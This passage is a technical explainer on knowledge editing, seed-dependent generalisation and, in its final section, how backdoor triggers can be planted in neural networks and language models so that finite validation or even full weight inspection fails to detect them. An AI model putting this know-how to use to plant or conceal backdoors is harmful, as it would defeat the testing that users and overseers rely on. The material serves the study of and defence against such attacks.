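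In tests by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout a series of 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, with or without the term that protects earlier edits, and was often larger than MEMIT's. One possible reason is that AlphaEdit blocks changes along directions above its eigenvalue threshold but penalizes changes along all directions below it equally, whereas MEMIT's penalty increases with the eigenvalue. With the paper's settings, changing the weights along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 carries a penalty of 150 per squared unit in MEMIT but only 10 in AlphaEdit.

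The method that Liu and colleagues propose, BetaEdit, keeps the projector but restores the penalty for changing values in K₀. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. They compared the methods on long series of single edits, using a stricter measure of efficacy that requires the new answer to be the model's most probable one. The results for Llama3-8B on CounterFact were:

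| Method | Efficacy after 5,000 edits | Efficacy after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% |

BetaEdit kept working for the most edits, but the model still degraded. Specificity, which here requires the correct answer to be the most probable one, fell from 21.8 per cent before editing to 10.2 per cent after 10,000 edits.

Removing parts of BetaEdit showed that controlling leakage was necessary but not sufficient for Llama3-8B. Without the penalty on K₀, efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits fell from 89 per cent to zero, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59 to 10. Leaving earlier edits out of the projector had the same effect, even with the penalty on K₀. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, removing either part hardly mattered, and efficacy stayed around 96 per cent.

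Liu and colleagues also proved that protecting earlier edits reduces the norm of the total update, provided that no two updates point in opposing directions. By the limit above, a smaller total update lowers the maximum leakage. This may explain why protecting earlier edits also preserved the model's general abilities.

### The reproduction study

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the released AlphaEdit code on the original models and extended the series to 10,000 edits. For Llama3-8B they found:

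| Edits | Efficacy | Specificity | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The last two columns are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. XSTest contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

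The figures for 2,000 edits closely match the original ones. All four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested at 5,000 edits had efficacy between 48 and 50 per cent. Efficacy compares the probabilities of two answers, so this is about what random preferences would give. GPT-J then recovered to 97.8 per cent at 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Using a stricter criterion, Liu and colleagues measured 95.9 per cent for AlphaEdit on GPT-J at 5,000 edits, so the dip may well be the artefact. Their result of zero for Llama3-8B supports a real collapse, but they made one edit at a time, not 100, and the reproduced model still scored well on MMLU and XSTest at 5,000 edits, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

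The decline in general abilities is clearer. Llama3-8B's MMLU score held at 0.60 through 3,000 edits, the longest series that Fang and colleagues had tested, then fell to 0.42 at 6,000 edits and 0.19 at 7,000. Its F1 score on XSTest was between 0.70 and 0.84 up to 5,000 edits, then dropped to 0.33 at 6,000 and stayed there. If that score is averaged over two equally common classes, a model would get about 0.33 by either refusing every request or answering every request. The edited model may therefore have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

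A smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, deteriorated much earlier. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000. The editing scores did not reveal this damage. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was still 97.5 per cent and specificity 66.5 per cent, about as good as for Llama3-8B.

In the original tests, AlphaEdit produced fluent text where other methods produced gibberish, but Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent text from the same models. They traced part of the problem to a function in the released code that mishandles batches of prompts of different lengths. Replacing the function helped the unedited models, but text from the edited ones stayed incoherent. They couldn't determine whether the remaining fault lay in the code or in the edits. The efficacy and specificity scores don't settle this, because they compare the probabilities of given answers without having the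 model generate text.

### Whether the projector does the preserving

If AlphaEdit's projector does not fully protect the model's existing knowledge, the method's success over the first few thousand edits needs another explanation. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceed AlphaEdit's threshold. If 50 of the 14,336 directions do, the projector P keeps more than 99.6 per cent of them and is almost the identity matrix, which would leave every edit unchanged.

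The projector P removes only a few directions, but the keys have their largest components in those directions, so counting them doesn't show how much P matters. Yang and colleagues therefore switched P off and left the rest of the method unchanged. Efficacy, specificity and success on reworded prompts stayed nearly the same over most of the range of settings they tried.

The term ‖ΔP‖², which penalises large updates, mattered much more. Yang and colleagues varied its coefficient from 0.00001 to 10. At the lowest value, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude over the series of edits and performance collapsed. At 0.0001 they still spiked at times, but from 0.001 upwards their size stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three editing scores varied by only 0.8 points on Llama and 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

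Lowering the threshold, so that P removes more directions, improved specificity. But efficacy and success on reworded prompts fell sharply, because the keys of the new facts partly lie in the same directions as the protected ones. The formula for a single edit shows how much the projection weakens it. Let s = k₁ᵀPk₁ be the squared length of the part of the new key that survives projection. The edit then moves the output s/(1 + s) of the way to its target. In the earlier example s was 4/3, so the output moved 4/7 of the way, from 1 to 5. If s were only 0.1, it would move 9 per cent of the way. Weakening the size penalty would bring the output closer to the target, but would require a much larger update.

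Yang and colleagues' method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and penalises changes to sensitive weights more heavily, as elastic weight consolidation does. After about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 88.8 on average over the three measures, compared with 87.7 for AlphaEdit. A version that penalised all weights equally and had no projector also scored 87.7, with slightly lower specificity than AlphaEdit. At this scale, simply limiting the size of the update did almost as well as the null-space method.

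Edits may need little protection of this kind because different subjects already have very different keys. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, compared with about 0.9 for differently worded prompts about the same subject. Without a projector, a single edit is proportional to r·k₁ᵀ, so it changes the value of another key in proportion to that key's dot product with the edited key, k₁. For a key of the same length and a similarity of 0.04, the change is at most 4 per cent of the change at k₁. Changes this small are harmless in a single edit but may add up over thousands of edits.

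### Two diagnoses compared

*BetaEdit* attributes the damage to leakage through an approximate null space, while *FisherEdit* finds that the approximate null space hardly matters and that the size penalty preserves the model. These seemingly different explanations are linked, because the limit on leakage is low only while the total update stays small.

The experiments differ mainly in the number of edits. Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, and at that scale a size penalty was enough. *BetaEdit* covers up to 10,000 single edits. In its tests on Llama3-8B, the size penalty did not prevent collapse at 5,000 edits unless it was combined with a penalty on K₀. Comparisons with MEMIT, which has no projector, suggest that the value of projection in long series depends on the model. At 5,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT did far better than AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B but worse on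 GPT-J, where its efficacy was 74.5 per cent against AlphaEdit's 95.9.

### Failures of the sample, the architecture and the method

AlphaEdit's updates follow directions in which its sample varies little, rather than exact null directions, so AlphaEdit doesn't guarantee equivalence even on that sample. Leakage therefore doesn't contradict the proof for null-space edits.

The drop in specificity and the loss of general abilities could have two causes. One is leakage, which changes the outputs on sampled keys and on keys similar to them. The other is that prompts unlike the sample can produce keys with components in directions that the edits were free to use. A perfect projector would remove only the first cause. One could separate the two by applying the same total update to the sampled keys, fresh keys from Wikipedia and keys from MMLU questions, then comparing how much the layer's output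 changes. Similar changes on the first two sets and a much larger change on the third would point to the second cause.

Some failures in the reproduction study have little to do with null spaces. AlphaEdit reached only 45 per cent efficacy on Gemma-2. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each block of hidden units before adding it to the residual stream, but AlphaEdit calculates its target values as if the output were added directly. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the normalisation may also undermine the protection of old facts. Normalisation could magnify leakage but could not break an exact null-space edit, because normalising equal vectors gives equal results. On Phi-3, efficacy was 46 per cent before editing and 49 per cent after. The unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost the same tiny probability as the capital of France, so this test could hardly show whether an edit had worked.

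Results also depend on which token supplies the key. Editing methods usually use the subject's last token, which differs between most facts. When Liu, Liu and Li instead used the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on Llama3-8B fell to 54.7 per cent after 300 edits, even though the method protected earlier edits. After 2,000 edits it was zero, compared with 95.6 per cent for edits at the subject token. With the prompt's last token, different facts had similar keys, so each new edit interfered with earlier ones.

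Knowledge editing is a demanding use of null-space edits, because the facts determine which keys the edit must target, and those keys may lie mostly in directions that the preserved data also occupy. Someone who can choose the trigger input, as in a malicious edit, can pick one with a large component outside those directions, so a much smaller update is enough and causes less leakage.

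## Networks that agree on training data and differ elsewhere

Null-space edits are deliberate, but ordinary training can also produce networks that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Two runs with different seeds can therefore learn different functions, even if the data, architecture and settings are the same.

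The three-weight row from the earlier examples is a simple case. Plain gradient descent leaves its component along the missing direction (1, 1, −1) as it was at the start, so different initial weights can lead to different final rows:

| Initial row | Final row | Outputs on the training data | Output on (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (5/3, −4/3, 1/3) | 2 and −1 | 1/3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | 2 and −1 | 1 |
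| (0, 0, −3) | (8/3, −1/3, −2/3) | 2 and −1 | 7/3 |

All three runs fit the data perfectly, and further training would not bring them closer together, but adding weight decay or a third training example at (1, 1, 0) would.

### The choice of optimiser

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the initial weights affect trained image classifiers. They varied the scale of these weights by a factor of 25 and trained ten networks at each scale on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the networks classified more than 99.5 per cent of the training images correctly at every scale. But average accuracy on new photographs fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the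 data instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

With the optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon, the gap was only 4 to 5 points. Adam used no weight decay in these runs, so adapting each weight's step size must have been enough to remove most of the dependence. With plain gradient descent, a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights together reduced the gap to 0.3 points. A well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed it entirely and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy. The optimiser and regularisation therefore help determine which of the many functions that fit the training data a run ends with. However, runs with equal average accuracy may still have ended with different functions.

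### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These networks can fail in different ways outside that distribution. The paper distinguishes underspecification from problems in the data themselves. In some photographs of skin, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they suspected were cancerous. Using the marks improves accuracy on such data, so one would expect every well-trained network to use them and to fail in the same way when they are absent.

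D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. Values of β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 4.5 per cent with the second. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

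Their main experiments used full-sized networks. In one, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds on the ImageNet photographs. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet images, on corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object in varied settings:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
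|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread on pixelated images was about 24 times the spread on ordinary ones, and a network's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted images. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score would therefore have helped little in finding one that is accurate on pixelated images. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger image collection, was more accurate on all these tests, but its spread was still about eight times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones.

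Although the copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, two copies gave different labels to 51 per cent of its images on average, compared with 16 per cent of ImageNet images. Part of the increase must come from the lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since networks that are wrong about an image can give it different wrong labels.

### Equal scores and equal predictions

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal scores on ImageNet, but any two made different predictions on about one image in six. Equal outputs on the whole support of the distribution are a stronger condition than equal predictions, and testing a finite sample of photographs cannot establish it. The three rows at the start of this section meet this condition if the distribution produces only combinations of the two training activations. Most experiments with trained networks establish only nearly equal scores,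 and some establish nearly equal predictions on a test set.

Language models with similar scores can also make different predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five runs each of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs' next-token distributions on held-out text, which is the language-model version of the behavioural loss. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the runs' predictions moved apart even as every run got better at predicting the text. Runs of the larger models then slowly became more similar again, but runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the runs were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning.

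Near-equal scores do force networks to agree if the scores are close enough to the best possible. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, derive this from an identity for squared error. Let M₁ and M₂ be the mean squared errors of two networks, and let M̄ be the error of a third predictor that outputs the average of their outputs. The mean squared difference between the two networks is then

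D = 2(M₁ + M₂ − 2M̄).

Networks A and B from the first section illustrate the identity. On the two test inputs, A outputs 1 and 0, B outputs 0 and 1, and each has an error of ½. Their average outputs ½ on both inputs, so its error is ¼, and D = 2(½ + ½ − ½) = 1. A and B can disagree this much only because their average has a much lower error than either network.

The average of two networks of a given size is itself a network of twice that size. If M₁ and M₂ are both within ε of the lowest error that any network of the doubled size can reach, M̄ is at most ε below either of them, so D is at most 4ε. This holds even when noise in the task makes all the errors large. Like the behavioural loss, D hardly limits how much the two networks differ on rare inputs, and it doesn't limit their differences outside the support at all.

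### Recurrent networks on longer sequences

In the widest study of this kind, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 different initialisations per task in the basic setting. The networks had to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a sine wave of a given frequency, or track a position from speed and direction. Training stopped shortly after the training error reached a fixed threshold for the task.

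On the memory task, that threshold was a mean squared error of 0.001. By the identity above, the outputs of two networks at the threshold have a mean squared difference of at most 0.004, or a typical difference of about 0.06 on a range from −1 to 1. These networks therefore had nearly equal outputs on the training data, as well as nearly equal scores. For the sine waves, which have the same output range, the threshold was 0.05, which allows a typical difference of about 0.45.

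Huang, Singh and colleagues measured how much the networks differed, which they call degeneracy, at three levels:

- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the sequences, or of the delay in the pulse task, and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's hidden activations change from one step to the next, and compared the rules after allowing for rotations and reflections.
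- For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the hidden units to make it as small as possible.

Two networks with the same error on long sequences may make errors on different sequences, so the behavioural measure can miss differences between them. The weight distance accounts for renumbering units but not for flipping their signs. Because the networks use tanh, this distance can be large even for two networks that compute the same function on every input.

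Four training choices affected these measures:

| Change | Spread in long-sequence error | Difference in dynamics | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | smaller | larger |
| Stronger feature learning | larger | smaller | larger |
| More hidden units | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty for high rank or many nonzero weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Making a task harder, for instance by adding channels to remember, constrains the network more, much as a third example would fix the row at the start of this section. The weights may grow further apart because harder tasks move them further from their random starting values.

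In feature learning, a network reshapes its hidden activations to suit the task instead of relying on the random ones it started with. This made the networks' dynamics more alike on the sequences they were trained on, but their errors on longer sequences varied more from network to network. Those errors also rose on average, and Huang, Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

Accuracy on sequences longer than those in training can vary widely between seeds. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained a recurrent network to keep a running total modulo 5 on sequences of up to 40 symbols. At length 80, mean accuracy across seven seeds was 69.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Adding an attention module that makes small corrections to the memory updates reduced the standard deviation to 8.3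 points, with a mean of 70.8 per cent. Switching off the corrections after training hardly changed either figure, so the module seems to have acted mainly by changing what the rest of the network learned.

### Language models on new kinds of input

Fine-tuning can produce the same pattern even when every run starts from identical weights. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system built on a language model with about 2 billion weights. All six runs used the same pretrained weights and the same 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, so the random seed controlled only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training (dropout).

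On held-out audiobooks, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error there. For a version with four times as many weights in its language model, the error rates of three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

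Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally the system treated different groups of speakers. Increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours made these measures depend more on the random seed. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced this dependence but did not remove it. More data may therefore help only if they constrain the network in new ways, though a direct comparison of variety and quantity was inconclusive.

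*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studies runs that differed from the start of pretraining. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test mixed cities from the two groups.

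The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5 per cent band, and after fine-tuning the median model answered 89 per cent of new single-group questions correctly. On mixed questions, the models' best accuracies during fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of this accuracy. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored 30 per cent or more.

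Yang and Park then tried to transfer the ability from a successful model to two unsuccessful ones. Training the unsuccessful models to match its next-token probabilities on the pretraining text brought their predictions closer, but after fine-tuning they still answered only 7 per cent of mixed questions correctly. Training them to match its activations in the fifth layer, both before and during fine-tuning, raised their scores to 28 and 27 per cent. The models still disagreed on the most likely token about 16 per cent of the time, so their predictions were never equal. The experiment also doesn't show that the pretrained models already computed different functions on unfamiliar inputs, because even exactly equivalent networks can diverge during further training, as Kim's rescaling tests showed. But the fine-tuned models did differ on mixed questions, including many that did equally well on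 single-group ones.

Variation between networks does not always increase with distance from the training data. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers learned one addition task with numbers up to length 16 and related tasks with numbers up to length 32. Five runs used the same data and differed only in their initial weights. On the main task, accuracy was stable up to length 16 but varied greatly between 17 and 32, where only some runs transferred what they had learned from the related tasks. Beyond length 32, accuracy was low in every run, which shows that networks can score similarly on very unfamiliar inputs because they all fail.

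### Why independent runs often agree

Other experiments have found that independently trained networks are very similar. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions of about 150,000 image classifiers that differed in architecture, optimiser, regularisation method and initialisation. Three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the structure in the distances between their predictions. Architecture visibly affected the path that training took, but the optimiser and regularisation had little effect. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same path.

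Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, can agree even more closely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes models with different architectures that generate identical images from the same noise. Large language models can also score very consistently across training runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on standard tasks. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on thousands of combinations of grammatical tests and training conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but one combination in ten had a gap of 0.16 or more.

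Most of this agreement is on familiar inputs. Mao and colleagues compared predictions on images from the datasets the networks were learning, and diffusion models generate images starting from the same kind of noise they saw in training. The result of Eaton and colleagues suggests that networks close to the best possible error should agree on such inputs, but it doesn't explain agreement on inputs that the training distribution never produces.

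A network's architecture makes some functions far more likely than others when its weights are chosen at random. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites experiments in which this bias accounts for much of the preference for certain functions seen in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The favoured functions tend to be simple. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. One reason is that when a function needs few hidden units, the weights of the remaining units can take many values, as long as those units stay off or cancel out.

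If one simple function fits the data and occupies far more of weight space than the others that fit, most runs will probably find it and so agree on new inputs too. If several functions fit equally well and are about equally easy to reach, the seed determines which one a run finds. This would explain why the same procedure can give stable results on one test, such as changed brightness, and scattered results on another, such as pixelation. It is also consistent with the smaller spread seen with harder tasks and more varied recordings, since both rule out some of the functions that would otherwise fit.

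Agreement between training runs is weak evidence that a network is right about unfamiliar inputs, because training can favor the same wrong function in every run. It is also weak evidence that the training data determine what the network does on those inputs. D'Amour and colleagues call retraining with new seeds a conservative test, since it samples only some of the networks that would do equally well. Editing the weights directly can also produce functions that training would almost never find.

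## Hidden triggers and what a finite test can rule out

Nobody chooses the unfamiliar inputs on which two training runs disagree, but someone who edits the weights can place a disagreement on an input that a tester is very unlikely to try. Such an input is called a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called a backdoor.

A clean test can rule out, with a stated confidence, high rates of misbehaviour on the distribution it samples. If a network misbehaves on a fraction p of that distribution, the chance that K independent inputs all give normal results is (1 − p)ᴷ. After K clean results, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/K). *REIN* (2026), a paper on when language models should decline to answer, uses a bound of this form, which is 31.23 per cent for 8 samples and 4.57 per cent for 64. The bound is 0.12 per cent for 2,500 samples, and lowering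 it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

This is useful against accidental faults, as long as the network receives the same kinds of input in use as in the test. It is much less useful against a backdoor, because a person who knows the trigger can enter it at any time, however rare it is in the test distribution.

### The ε–Δ definition

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, give a precise definition of the tester's problem. The owner of a network F keeps a secret validation set V of at most M inputs, together with F's outputs on them. An attacker who knows M but not V replaces F with a modified network F′. For given numbers ε ≥ 0 and Δ > 0, the attack succeeds if

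- |F′(u) − F(u)| ≤ ε for every input u in V, and
- |F′(u\*) − F(u\*)| ≥ Δ for some input u\* that the attacker knows and the owner does not.

Here F is one output number, such as a classifier's score for one class. Usually Δ is large enough to change the answer. The definition depends only on whether the answers have changed, not on whether any of them are correct.

The first condition limits the largest difference on V, so the behavioural loss on V is at most ε². If every validation input is between 1 and 2, network D from the first section meets both conditions relative to A, with ε = 0 and Δ = 1 for the trigger x = 3.

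An attacker who could see V could meet the first condition with a null-space edit alone. Keeping V secret is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how likely the secret inputs are to resemble the trigger.

### Why an exact symmetry cannot plant a trigger

An exact symmetry can never meet the second condition, because F′(x) = F(x) for every input x. The difference at u\* is therefore zero, whichever input u\* is. The same is true of any other exact equivalence. Changing the weights along an architecture's symmetries cannot add a trigger, however many free directions those symmetries provide.

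Parameter directions that preserve the outputs on V but change them elsewhere leave room for hidden triggers. To first order, the number of independent directions of this kind is the functional dimension minus the rank of the Jacobian on V. This number grew during training in the digit classifiers of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues.

A symmetry can still help hide a backdoor created by other changes. A renumbered and rotated copy of a backdoored network responds to the same trigger, but nearly all of its weights differ from those of the network before the attack. Comparing the two files weight by weight therefore no longer shows what the attacker edited.

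Equivalent networks can also diverge under later processing, as Kim's two versions of ELECTRA did when pruning removed different heads. Testing a network before pruning or quantisation therefore does not test the version that people will use.

Conversely, an exact rewrite can protect a network from later training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for networks that output 0 or 1 in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The rewritten network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote, which gives the same output as the original on every input. A small change to any single weight can't alter the vote, so all the derivatives are zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The rewrite adds no trigger, but it keeps gradient descent from removing an existing one. The result depends on the output being 0 or 1, so it doesn't carry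 over directly to networks with smooth outputs.

### High dimension and silent units

A layer with n activations represents each input as a point in n dimensions. A ReLU unit that takes this layer as input is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If the trigger is on that side and all the validation inputs are on the other, the unit can change the output for the trigger without affecting the validation results.

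In high dimensions, most points are on the off side of such a boundary. In n dimensions, the dot product of a fixed unit vector and a random one is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.07 in 200. The share of random unit vectors whose dot product with the fixed one exceeds 0.3 falls from 35 per cent in three dimensions to less than 0.001 per cent in 200. A unit that switches on only above 0.3 would therefore almost never respond to an unrelated input in 200 dimensions.

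With a ReLU, ε can be zero, because a unit that is off adds nothing to the output. The modified network then matches the original bit for bit on V, so a stricter tolerance doesn't help the owner. A sigmoid unit would leave a tiny difference, because its output approaches 0 without reaching it.

### How large a validation set must be

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) introduced the problem and gave a first bound in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They assume that the attacker can choose the trigger's activation at random from an n-dimensional ball that contains the activations of all M validation inputs. The attack then succeeds with probability at least 1 − M/(2γ)ⁿ, where γ < 1 limits how far the validation inputs may extend in the trigger's direction, relative to the trigger itself. With γ = 0.9, this bound falls to zero when M reaches 1.8ⁿ,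 which is 357 inputs for n = 10, about 127,000 for n = 20 and about 10⁵¹ for n = 200.

The 2021 theorem also covers triggers that stand out less and attackers who are less precise. The attacker picks a random activation, then needs a real input that approximately produces it. Let α be the error between the two activations, relative to the length of the chosen one. Tyukin and colleagues' example has 200 dimensions, 2,500 validation inputs and a trigger only a third of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge.

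Their bound has the form 1 − Mp, where p limits the chance that any one validation input reveals the change. It can therefore be solved for M, which gives the smallest validation set that could have an even chance of revealing the attack:

| Error α | Guaranteed chance that 2,500 inputs miss the change | Same, for well-spread data | Fewest inputs for an even chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
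| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 28,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 | 1,400 |
| 0.10 | none | 0.886 | 70 |

The second and fourth columns use the same bound, which becomes negative at α = 0.10 and so guarantees nothing. If the number of dimensions doubled to 400 and α stayed at 0.01, the 28,000 would become more than 200 million.

The last column gives minimum sizes, and a set that large may still miss the change, because the lack of a guarantee for the attacker doesn't guarantee detection. The probability comes from the attacker's random choice, so the bound applies to any V of the given size within the ball. Choosing the validation inputs more carefully can't raise the chance of detection beyond what the bound allows unless the owner knows something about the trigger.

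The third column comes from another theorem, which assumes that the validation inputs are a random sample whose activations do not cluster in small regions. Under this assumption, a less precise attacker still has a good chance of success, and the validation set has to grow exponentially with the dimension to counter the attack.

Activations in real networks are often less spread out. Tyukin and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a secret set of 2,475 images. The set failed to detect the change in all 20 trials that added a unit to the network, and in 17 of the 20 that kept the network at its original size. When the attack used only about 30 per cent of the available dimensions, these numbers fell to 10 and 8. Doubling the distance between the trigger's activation and that of the ordinary image it was based on raised them back to 20 and 17.

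On CIFAR-10 photographs, a secret set of 1,000 images revealed seven of 20 changes. The layer involved had 128 units, but on average only about nine had nonzero activations per image. Ordinary validation can therefore catch some of these attacks when the activations use few dimensions. But a narrow layer is not a complete defence, because the theorem allows the success probability to approach 1 in any fixed dimension if the attacker can match activations precisely enough, though this may require very large weights.

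For language models, *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) replaces layer width with an intrinsic dimension, which measures how easily pairs of activations can be separated. The chance that a random prompt sets off a given edit falls exponentially as this dimension grows. A second theorem gives a similar result for a fixed prompt and a random trigger, so hand-picking a prompt is also unlikely to reveal a random trigger. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) found that edits made under a null-space constraint could stay dormant on ordinary inputs in several safety-trained language models and still produce harmful answers when a trigger was present.

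### Triggers that no feasible search can find

A tester can choose each new query based on earlier answers instead of using a fixed validation set. To cover such searches, Goldwasser and colleagues define detection as a game in which a tester receives a network from either an honest training procedure or a backdoored version of it, and has to guess which. The tester's advantage is the difference between the probabilities of answering "backdoored" in the two cases. The backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the problem grows.

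In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also receives the network's full description, including its weights.

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. These are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored network differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Someone with the key can turn any input into a trigger by changing a small part of it, but nobody else can find a difference with a feasible number of queries.

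A simpler version uses a checksum in place of a signature. If the checksum has 40 bits, any given input passes with a probability of about one in a trillion, so random testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor. But a tester who can read the weights could work out the checksum and produce a trigger. With a signature, even someone who has all the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the two networks differ. A tester may still be able to see from the weights that the network contains a signature check, and so know that there is a backdoor without being able to activate it.

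### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box theorem, for networks with one hidden layer of cosine units. The hidden weights are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights. This method is known as random Fourier features. A further result, with a sketched proof, covers a similar type of ReLU network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks in July 2026. The results differ in what they assume and in which testers they cover:

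| Networks | Testers covered | Assumption needed for the hiding |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of random cosine units | polynomial time, with all weights and the training data | certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | polynomial time, with all weights and the training data | finding a planted clique is hard |
| Deep networks with a random first layer | unlimited computing power, with all weights | none |

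A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the lattice problems here involve finding short vectors in it. A planted clique is a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

In all three cases, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that set the fixed weights and otherwise follows the honest procedure. So proof that the training code ran correctly on the right data would not rule out a backdoor. The tester would also need assurance that nobody had tampered with the random numbers.

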